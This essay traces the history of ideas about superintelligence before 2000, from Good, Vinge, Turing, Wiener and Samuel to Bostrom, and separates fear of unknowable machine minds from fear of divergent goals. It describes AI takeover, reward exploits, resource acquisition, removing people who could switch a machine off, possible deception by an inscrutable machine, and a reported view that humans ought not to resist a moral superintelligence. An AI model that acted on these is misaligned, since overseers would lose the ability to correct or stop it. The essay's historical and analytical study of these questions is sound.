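# Unknowable minds or alien goals: what pessimists about superintelligence feared before 2000

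## Who doubted before 2000 that superintelligence would be kind?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. From the 1950s on, a few mathematicians, roboticists, philosophers and science-fiction writers asked what would happen if somebody built one. Many of them looked forward to it, but a smaller number said nobody could count on such a mind to be kind to humans.

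The usual definition of "superintelligence" came late. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains "in practically every field", and he counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual could but perform worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be a computer, a network, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it would be conscious.

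In *FAQ* (1998), a message to an email list, Bostrom called a human-like mind running at high speed a weak superintelligence, and one that is also better in quality a strong superintelligence. He explained the difference with the example of a dog's brain, which would not become the equal of a human one no matter how fast it ran. Vernor Vinge had used the same example to make the same distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

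### The intelligence explosion

Why expect such a mind at all? The best-known argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes him two more sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

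1. People build a first machine, M1, that meets Good's definition.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so M1 does it better than any human.
3. M1 can therefore design a better machine than the best that humans can design. Humans designed M1, so the new machine, M2, can be better than M1.
4. M2 surpasses M1 as a designer in the same way, so M2 can design something better than M2, and so on.

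Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers lists several conditions for the argument. Intelligence must be comparable between systems, and each machine in the series must do what it is capable of, which a disaster, a ban or disinclination could prevent. Steps 1 to 4 show that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much, and a series such as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 rises for ever without reaching 2. Chalmers therefore adds a separate premise that slightly superhuman machines will lead to vastly superhuman ones, meaning machines at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", but thought it "odds on" that there was none.

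That essay also describes the explosion in more everyday terms. Good proposed that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, we could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. We could then educate the machine, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was more cautious, and thought it more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century.

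People often run Good's argument together with another one, about speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on the subject, compressed it into a few lines in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once machines of human ability do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months. The intervals add up to a finite time:

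2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Chalmers points out that physics rules this out, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit. The two arguments are independent, since machines could become more intelligent without becoming faster, or the reverse.

Almost everything in these arguments concerns ability. The machine must be willing to produce its successor (Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish one might not be), but no other premise concerns what it wants. A reader could accept every step and still not know whether the result would cure diseases or exterminate the human race. Good was aware of this. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes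 the sentence without this proviso, and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had already dropped it in 1968.

### The singularity, and the hopes attached to it

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the prospect its popular name. In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he said he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He followed with a short piece in Omni magazine in January 1983, and wrote the full essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993.

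Good had described a runaway process in the design of machines, and Vinge used the word "singularity" to describe how that process would limit foresight. In the Omni piece he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, and in 1993 he defined the singularity as the point at which people have to give up their old models and "a new reality rules". His reason was that the creative impetus would no longer come from us. He had first met the problem when writing fiction, because he could not write a plausible story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

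Good wrote about a machine, but Vinge thought the greater intelligence might equally come from a computer network that "wakes up", from people closely joined to computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" before Vinge did, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, but von Neumann was talking about ever faster technical progress. Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. People still use the word loosely, some for accelerating change and others for Good's intelligence explosion. In 2007 Yudkowsky labeled Vinge's version the "event horizon" school, after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer sees nothing.

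Many who accepted some version of this story were cheerful about it, mainly because they thought that greater intelligence would bring greater wisdom, or that the new minds would be our descendants or even ourselves. Marvin Minsky combined these ideas in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), where he wrote that people would augment their brains to gain wisdom and eventually replace them entirely. Robots would inherit the earth, he said, "but they will be our children". The roboticist Hans Moravec had called his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and he returned to the theme in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Bostrom reported that transhumanists tended to hope to become superintelligences themselves, and to anyone with that hope, the question of how a superintelligence would treat humans must have seemed less pressing. Clarke was hopeful for a different reason. In *The Mind of the Machine*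 (*Playboy*, December 1968), he foresaw "no areas of conflict" between the two societies for a long time to come. He also thought that the machines' eventual goals would be wholly incomprehensible to us, but this does not seem to have troubled him.

### The doubters

Worry about machines taking over is older than computers. Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2012) begins his timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for every machine to be destroyed before machines became the superior race. Alan Turing, who had worked with computers, said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

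Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in living things and machines. In a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, he warned that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and be dangerous for that reason, even if they do not exceed human intelligence. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. The journal Science published the lecture on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener was not discussing superintelligence, but he belongs in this section because he denied that machines will necessarily stay obedient to the people who build them.

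Good first described the intelligence explosion in the same year as Wiener's lecture, in a research report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He returned to the subject in 1962, 1965 and 1970. Fewer sources discuss it after that. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that a merely intelligent man could hardly hope to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, and Vinge made a similar point in *Omni* nine years later.

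In the late 1980s and the 1990s, roboticists also wrote about the danger. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he recommended building them anyway, because a culture that stopped growing would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it could not survive. Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, published on the dangers of ultraintelligent machines in 1990. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, followed with the book *March of the Machines* in 1997.

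By then much of the argument had moved to email. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to outgrow human limits, and their mailing list had been running since 1991. Its public archive starts in 1996, so the first five years of discussion are largely lost to historians. The best-documented exchange took place in 1998. Robin Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that talk about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. They included Minsky, Moravec, Good, who was in his eighties, and Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the list. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) opens with a message from Hal Finney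 under the subject line "Are posthumans understandable?"

### Refusing to assume kindness, and expecting harm

Calling all these people pessimists mixes up two attitudes: refusing to assume that a superintelligence will be kind, and expecting it to do harm. Someone who puts the chance of a kind superintelligence at 60 per cent has only the first attitude, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent has both. Showing that the arguments for kindness fail is enough to justify the first, but expecting harm requires some positive reason to think that things will go badly.

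Most of the doubters only refused to assume that superintelligence would be kind. Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. Bostrom included general wisdom in his definition of superintelligence, but he evidently did not think this guaranteed kindness. In the same message, he said the "big question" was how to raise the chances that superintelligences would benefit humans instead of harming them. Vinge sounds darker. He asked how bad the new era could be, answered "pretty bad", and named human extinction as one possibility. Yet he also described a best case, in which humans become "their own successors", and he gave no odds for either.

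Wiener came closer to expecting harm. He wrote that "disastrous results are to be expected" wherever people couple two agencies essentially foreign to each other, but that forecast is conditional, and people might avoid such arrangements. Moravec was surer than any of them that machines would displace biological humans, but he did not count this as a loss because he regarded the machines as humanity's heirs. Only people who reject that view would consider the displacement he predicted a harm.

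Whichever attitude a writer took, there could be two reasons for it. The writer might have thought that nobody can know what a mind so far above ours would do, or that it would want something other than what we want. The difference matters for the history of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012 in "The Superintelligent Will". The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone who thinks superintelligent minds are beyond our understanding can doubt their kindness without believing the thesis, so we still have to ask which of the early doubters, if any, had arrived at it before 2000.

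## How can fear of an unknowable mind be told apart from fear of different goals?

People who worry about superintelligence sometimes call its goals "alien", which can mean either that humans could not understand the goals or that humans would understand them but not share them. A householder, for example, understands what a burglar wants but still locks the door. Readers have to separate the two meanings to find out what an author feared, which is harder because each fear comes in several versions.

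"Unknowable" alone can stand for at least four claims:

1. Humans cannot predict the machine's particular actions.
2. Humans cannot predict the outcome, meaning the state of the world that those actions will bring about.
3. Humans cannot know the machine's goals.
4. Humans could not understand the machine even if it explained itself.

The claims in the list get stronger from first to last. None of them follows from the one before, though it is easy to assume that it does.

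### From unpredictable moves to incomprehensible minds

The claim about particular actions has the best support. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a short proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions as the superintelligence, and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

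The proof is compatible with many successful predictions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance, and in a simple enough setting a human can match any intellect. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player. The proof can establish at most that we will fail to predict some decisions. Those failures are most likely in rich and unfamiliar settings.

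The event horizon school goes further, claiming that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky set out its reasoning in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): to know where IBM's chess program Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. The conclusion does not follow, because Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves but still knew that it would try to win, and could be confident that it would beat most opponents.

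Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how probable you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its own moves by drawing at random from your list. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but you expect to do far better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move that you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a blunder. Knowing that Deep Blue is good at getting what it is after lets you predict something about how the game will end that you could not have worked out from your guesses about single moves.

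This works only because you know Deep Blue's goal. But knowing the goal isn't always enough to predict the outcome. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, you know that both are trying to win, but you can't say which will. A goal can also be too vague to predict an outcome from. Yampolskiy mentions systems whose overall goal people may know only in the abstract, such as making the world better.

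A machine can be comprehensible even when its goals are unknown. In an example from Arbital, humans find a giant alien machine and have no idea what it is for. They could still understand much of how it works, guessing that its metal pipes are made of something hard so that they keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently. If the builders later explained the machine's purpose, humans might easily understand that too.

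Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defines incomprehensibility as the inability of any human to completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. One of his examples is a lender's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and its weight is accurate but useless. People can follow one that lists only the two most important facts, but it leaves out 98 others that affected the decision. He adds that a programmer could in principle convert any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which humans could read but not understand.

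His definition is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only the complete understanding of some decisions. A chess novice who cannot follow a grandmaster's analysis still knows that the grandmaster wants to win. People can also easily mistake a missing explanation for an impossible one. In an example from Arbital, someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution without an explanation or a demonstration, but the example gives no reason to think that a patient teacher could not explain it.

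### Four ways to end up with different goals

Value divergence is the claim that a superintelligence will or may have goals that differ from human goals. People give very different reasons for expecting it, and some of these reasons are hardly compatible.

One reason a machine's goals may differ from ours is that its makers stated its purpose badly, so it pursues what they said rather than what they meant. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) describes video-game systems that learn to collect rewards through exploits their makers never intended. Such a system may move in circles indefinitely, picking up rewards and ignoring the game. The goal here is a distorted copy of a human one, and someone with more foresight might have written it correctly.

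A goal can also be arbitrary, or one that no human intended even in garbled form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial intelligence whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. In 1998 his example was a machine that turns the universe into park benches. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values. To explain why we find this hard to believe, he compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but they are close together in the space of all possible minds, and an artificial mind could be very far from both.

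Competition and selection would produce more familiar goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent space alien to have fairly familiar motives, to do with food, injury, disease or offspring, because it would have evolved. If machines compete for resources and the winners make more machines, the survivors may well be those that put their own survival and growth first. Their goals would differ from ours mainly in whose survival they concern. Similarly, two farmers who want the same field have the same goal in one sense, but they come into conflict because each wants the field for himself.

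A writer who fears evolved machines might well deny that intelligence and goals are independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this idea, known as the orthogonality thesis, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Someone could agree with this argument and still expect a war with the machines over energy and land.

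The remaining reason, and the oddest, starts from moral convergence, the view that sufficiently intelligent minds find out what is right and act on it. Nothing guarantees that what is right will be good for us, though people usually offer this view as a reassurance. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, describes how things could go wrong. Every rational agent has a reason to want knowledge, whatever its other goals. In trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and abandon their earlier goals to serve it. The essay calls our usual optimism that such a God would care about humans "illicitly anthropocentric". Machines built to be friendly might realise that humans do not matter and reluctantly set us aside.

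*Superintelligence odds and ends II*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), discusses a more concrete case from Bostrom's book of that year. Suppose that the true morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine that acted on it might convert the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", a material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains are not efficient at this, so we would all die. Bostrom was inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and convert everything else, but Häggström objects that this would be an enormous wrong by the standard of that morality. He adds a bleaker version in which the machine discovers that every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best possible total is then zero, so the machine would try to exterminate everything that can feel.

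Someone can consistently fear a superintelligence's goals and also believe that all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same ones. That belief contradicts the orthogonality thesis, as Häggström notes. Fearing different goals therefore doesn't require accepting the thesis. It requires believing only that a superintelligence might have some goal other than ours, while the thesis covers more or less every goal and every level of intelligence. Dung similarly observes that the thesis implies that a superintelligence could have bad goals, but may be logically stronger than that claim. He even allows that a morally adequate superintelligence might end the human race if that were the right thing to do, in which case we probably ought not to resist it.

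### Two questions to ask of a text

Two questions help a reader tell which fear an author had. Would the author still be afraid if told what the machine's goals were? Would the author still be afraid if humans could follow the machine's every thought? "Follow" here means to understand the thoughts soon enough to act on them. Under a looser definition, Yampolskiy's tree of "if" statements would count as something humans can follow.

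Suppose a machine's thinking is inscrutable, but everyone knows that it wants only for humans to flourish, in a sense that humans themselves would accept. One day it dams a river, and when people ask why, it gives an answer ten million pages long that nobody can follow. A person might well find this frightening, because the machine might have made a mistake that no human could catch, and because humans have lost their say in the matter either way. This is a fear of unknowability. Hearing about the machine's goals would not relieve it, since the person already knows that they are good. Being able to follow the machine's thoughts would, since humans could then see what the dam was for and check the reasoning.

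Religion has an older version of this case. Sceptical theists hold that God may well have reasons beyond human understanding for allowing evil, so we cannot conclude that an evil is pointless because it looks pointless to us (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). The parallel also raises the question of how anyone would know that such a being is good, since its own word may not be enough. Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, discusses the objection that if sceptical theism is true, God's testimony cannot give us knowledge. He himself attributes the problem to the amount of inscrutable evil in the world and to what he regards as God's record of deception. An inscrutable machine might likewise lie to us, perhaps for our own good.

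Evidence of its kindness would have to come from elsewhere, and Bostrom suggests two possible sources. Competent designers might have given the machine a goal it stably pursues, or the machine might have started as a copy of a human brain and kept that person's motives. He warns, though, that copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. Neither source requires anyone to understand the machine's reasoning, so the case is at least coherent.

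Suppose humans can read a machine completely and see that it wants only to count grains of sand. Anyone who feared it because nobody knew what it wanted no longer has that reason, and may be relieved, because counting sand sounds harmless. Bostrom argues that the machine would still be dangerous, because it would have a use for more computers and energy and a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Finishing the count would not necessarily stop it. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose goal is to produce exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then test repeatedly whether there really were 32, gaining a little certainty each time. As long as it had nothing better to do, it would go on testing and acquiring resources for further tests.

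People who could follow the sand-counter's thoughts would know all this in advance, and they might switch the machine off while it was still weak. But if it was already too strong for them, they would only understand in detail why it was taking their land. The fear may shrink under the two questions, but it remains under both, and it is a fear of different goals.

The question about thoughts is enough to classify most of the fears. The question about goals identifies one particular complaint, that nobody knows the machine's goals. An author who is told the goals can no longer make that complaint, but may well have a new one about the goals themselves.

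### Four combinations

The two invented machines fill two places in a table with four.

| | Shares human goals | Has different goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans can know it** | A readable, kind machine: no reason for either fear | The readable sand-counter: fear of different goals only |
| **Humans cannot know it** | The inscrutable, kind machine: fear of unknowability only | An inscrutable machine with goals of its own: both fears |

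Bostrom argues that a mind with bizarre goals can still behave predictably, though people tend to assume otherwise. If you know that a machine's goal is to count sand, you can predict that it will pursue that goal, and the more intelligent it is, the more resourceful you should expect it to be. He also thinks that humans could predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its final goals. Survival and resources are useful for almost any final goal, so a wide range of machines would pursue them as instrumental goals, meaning goals an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. These predictions do not cover which steps the machine will take.

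Many authors had both fears. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who warned that because the machines' thoughts will be incomprehensible, we "will not be able to sort out" the effect of conflicts between their interests and ours. Hibbard's argument needs both fears, because the conflicting interests create the problem and the incomprehensible thoughts prevent us from sorting it out.

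Holding both fears is awkward only if an author insists that humans can know nothing about the machine's goals. The table describes machines as they are, so an observer who knew nothing about a machine's goals could not tell which of the two lower corners it belonged in. Such an author would need a reason to be confident that the goals will differ from ours. One possible reason is that if human minds are a tiny cluster among the possible ones, a mind we know nothing about will probably lie outside it. But an author who gives this reason is claiming more than that the machine is unknowable, because it assumes that possible minds vary widely in their goals and that nothing makes the intelligent ones converge.

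### "It may be hostile" and "it can have any goal"

Words such as "may" and "can" often obscure the difference between those two positions. Someone who says "for all we know, it may be hostile" is describing the state of our information. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, such claims depend on a body of information, such as what we currently know, and not on the laws of logic or science. Someone who has never looked it up can truthfully say that the thousandth decimal of pi may be a 7, even though it is a 9 and could never have been anything else.

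The claim that a mind can be brilliant and have any goal is about which minds could exist, so its truth doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Bostrom says explicitly that his orthogonality thesis is a claim of this kind, about logical possibility. Even if the thesis is true, giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be extremely hard in practice.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone who is fairly sure that great intelligence always brings goodness, but admits a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, can reject the orthogonality thesis and still say that a superintelligence may be hostile, for all we know. An engineer who accepts the thesis, and so believes that hostile superintelligences are possible, might still know that one particular machine is kind from having built and checked it.

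Some wordings could express either claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the orthogonality thesis roughly as the claim that training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On its own, "does not guarantee" might mean only that we have no right to be confident about the system's goals. But the paper also makes the stronger claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals. People can also be ignorant about what is possible. Häggström finds the orthogonality thesis plausible, but points out that nobody has deduced it from anything, and he cannot rule out some unknown principle of nature that leads every sufficiently intelligent creature to discover morality and obey it.

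When an early writer says that a superintelligent machine may be dangerous, one way to tell the two fears apart is to ask what would make the writer withdraw the claim. If "may" expresses ignorance, evidence that the particular machine was safe would be enough. If the claim is about what goals minds can have, refuting it would require showing that intelligence rules out certain goals. When Good wrote in 1959 that an intelligence explosion might lead either to utopia or to extermination, he could have meant only that nobody knew which, without holding any view about what goals a mind can have.

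## What did Wiener, Turing and Good fear?

In the 1959 report, right after the sentence about utopia and extermination, Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". When Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, he did not discuss their aims. Wiener examined the matter in more depth than either of them, explaining how a machine could ruin people while pursuing exactly the aim they had given it, and why they might not notice in time.

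### Turing's forecast

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

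Turing's conclusion that machines would take control does not follow from their long life and quick wits. Those traits might make a machine able to take control, but he gave no reason why it would want to, or why humans would hand control over. He came closer to the fear of unknowable minds when he told intellectuals worried about their jobs that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. This sounds more like a joke about hard work than a claim that nobody would succeed.

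Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year. Turing asked where humans would stand if a thinking machine were cleverer than they are. People might keep such machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at well-chosen moments, but he thought the species would still feel "greatly humbled". Answering the two test questions would not relieve this fear of being surpassed. Turing was imagining machines that obey, so knowing their goals would not help. Nor would understanding their thinking, since a chess player who understands every move of a better opponent still loses.

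Butler had left out motives too. In his letter of 1863, which lukeprog quotes, he wrote that people were daily giving machines more power to regulate themselves. This power would be to machines what intellect had been to humans, who would eventually become the inferior race. Butler expected this because the machines' power kept growing, whatever they wanted or thought. That may be why his remedy was so crude and allowed no exceptions. If he had blamed the machines' motives, he might have spared the harmless ones.

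### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that humans could interfere with a machine at any time, so they dismissed Butler's prediction. Wiener cited the checkers program in reply.

The simplest game-playing program gives a numerical weight to such things as the pieces it has gained and how freely they can move, then chooses the play with the highest total. Its style never changes, so an opponent can learn to trick it. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weights go best with the recorded victories rather than the defeats. It then plays with the new weights, and the old tricks may fail. Its way of playing has changed, but its goal is still to win. Wiener credited such programs with originality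 in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, but he did not suggest that their goal might change.

The trouble starts when a machine's goal doesn't match what people want. Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a "push-button war". Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would have changed by then anyway. Its programmers would have to train it on a war game with rules for deciding who had won. If those rules did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

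Wiener's civilian example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt on a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener found the same pattern in old tales about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener called the magic in such tales literal-minded. The talisman grants the wish as spoken, but in a way the man would have ruled out if he had thought of it.

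Wiener feared that a machine's goals could differ from ours because we had stated our purpose badly. He warned about coupling "two agencies essentially foreign to each other", and went on to blame incomplete communication about the purpose they were meant to share, rather than strange desires in the machine.

Two passages fit this reading badly. In one of the tales Wiener lists, a fisherman frees a genie from a sealed vessel and finds that the genie has vowed to destroy him. More careful wording would not have helped the fisherman. In the other passage, about slavery, Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them and also want him to obey, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined clever Greek philosophers dominating the duller Romans who owned them, and he warned that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer as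 machines worked at a higher and higher psychological level. But he did not explain how a machine would come to have wishes of its own, as a Greek slave did before anyone bought him.

Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reads the essay as turning the machine domination in Butler's fiction into a reality. That reading fits the remarks about slavery better than the war machine, which ruins the country by following the rules of a game, without dominating anyone.

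### Understanding that comes too late

Most badly stated orders do little harm, because people see the result and correct the order. An owner who noticed the first unsold bottles could stop the factory. Wiener thought fast learning machines would leave people no time to make such corrections.

Wiener did not think machines would be incomprehensible. He allowed that people could perhaps understand, "sooner or later", the behaviour of any machine they can build. But understanding it might take far longer than the machine takes to act, and he would not promise an answer within any given number of years or even generations. Similarly, a car may run into a wall before its driver can react to what he perceives. Wiener therefore wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance.

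Wiener compared this situation to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which a patient's muscles may work well but he can no longer sense his position from them, and so cannot stand up. People may have a working off switch but lack the information they need to know when to use it. They may also know that something is wrong but not how to stop it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and is close to drowning when the master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

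Speed is only part of the cause. When a program learns, its designer no longer effectively understands many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions, or even what the "real tactical intentions" behind its operations may be. A slower machine would give people more time, but that might not be enough, because a designer could watch every weight in the checkers program change, one at a time, and still not understand the purpose of its moves.

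Wiener connected the two worries. He wrote that if we use a machine whose action is too "fast and irrevocable" for us to interfere with efficiently once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". An imitation will often do if people can improve it as they go along, but if they cannot interfere, they have to get the purpose right the first time. Irrevocability matters as much as speed, because people may notice a mistake at once and still be unable to undo it. The man with the monkey's paw understands immediately what has gone wrong and has two wishes left. He uses one to bring his son back, but a ghost knocks at the door, and he needs the other to send it away.

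The owner of the bottle factory already knows the machine's goal, so being told it would not comfort him. He would be saved if he could follow the machine's every thought in time to act, so by that test his fear is that the machine is unknowable. But the right purpose would also have saved him, however little he understood of the machine's workings. The disaster requires both a wrong purpose and late understanding, so people can prevent it by removing either. The test questions don't show this because neither covers what would happen if someone corrected the goal.

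Wiener expected problems whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster, so the danger does not depend on the machine being a strange kind of mind either. In his last example, science, the human is the fast partner. He wrote that fifty years of science are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist can only partly check his belief that research serves the human ends he cares about. Wiener concluded that people should not assume that the faster they rush to use new powers, the better.

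### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

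The dispute reached the newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over man's world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Samuel's argument works against the idea that machines will develop desires out of nowhere. It therefore has some force against Wiener's comparison with slaves, but it doesn't answer the monkey's paw. The war machine has no will of its own and pursues exactly the goal its programmers specified. The disaster comes from the gap between that goal and what they wanted. Samuel's subsidiary intentions make this problem worse, if anything. If a programmer specifies only the goal of winning on points, the machine might still derive the sacrifice of a city from it by the programmer's own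 rules.

The argument also fails against late understanding, because "put in" has two senses. All the theorems of geometry are in the axioms, since they follow from them, but a person can know the axioms and not know most of the theorems. Good gave an example in 1962. A computer had to prove that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB, with O at the top, are equal. It compared the triangle with the same triangle read backwards, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, so the two triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good thought that some of the machines' proofs were better than those their programmers would have thought of. He added that the cliché about a computer doing only what its programmers tell it to had "begun to wear thin". A machine's war plan could presumably surprise its programmers too, and unpleasantly.

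Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on Wiener's paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery", Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. But he also quoted Wiener's statement from about 1952 that the machine's dangers are not those of an independent will but those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which Samuel thought was still true. The two men therefore seem to have mostly agreed that the machine had no will of its own, but differed over how reassuring that was. Samuel objected to people who blamed the computer for man's failings. Wiener worried that a fast machine acting on those failings would do harm, such as bankrupting the owner of the bottle factory, regardless of who was to blame.

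### Good's docile machine

Lukeprog's timeline quotes Good's remark about giving machines the aim of serving human beings, and the wording matches the original report. Good based the report on a lecture at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights on 17 December 1958, so he may have made the remark there, a year before Wiener spoke in Chicago.

The report also defines learning in a way that suggests how Good thought about aims. An organization with an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it learns if it modifies the procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. It can also learn to improve its method of improvement, which Good called learning of type II, and so on. At each level the procedure changes, while Good takes the aim as given. On this view, a machine that serves people could become far more capable without any change in its aim. The same would presumably be true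 of a hostile machine, though Good did not say so.

In 1962 Good wrote that machines would have to be properly "motivated" (his quotation marks). He anticipated the objection that a machine cannot be motivated because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, and that machines might have feelings after all. He expected people to train a machine much as they train a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement and later by talking to it. He seems not to have worried that the training might instil something other than what the trainers intended.

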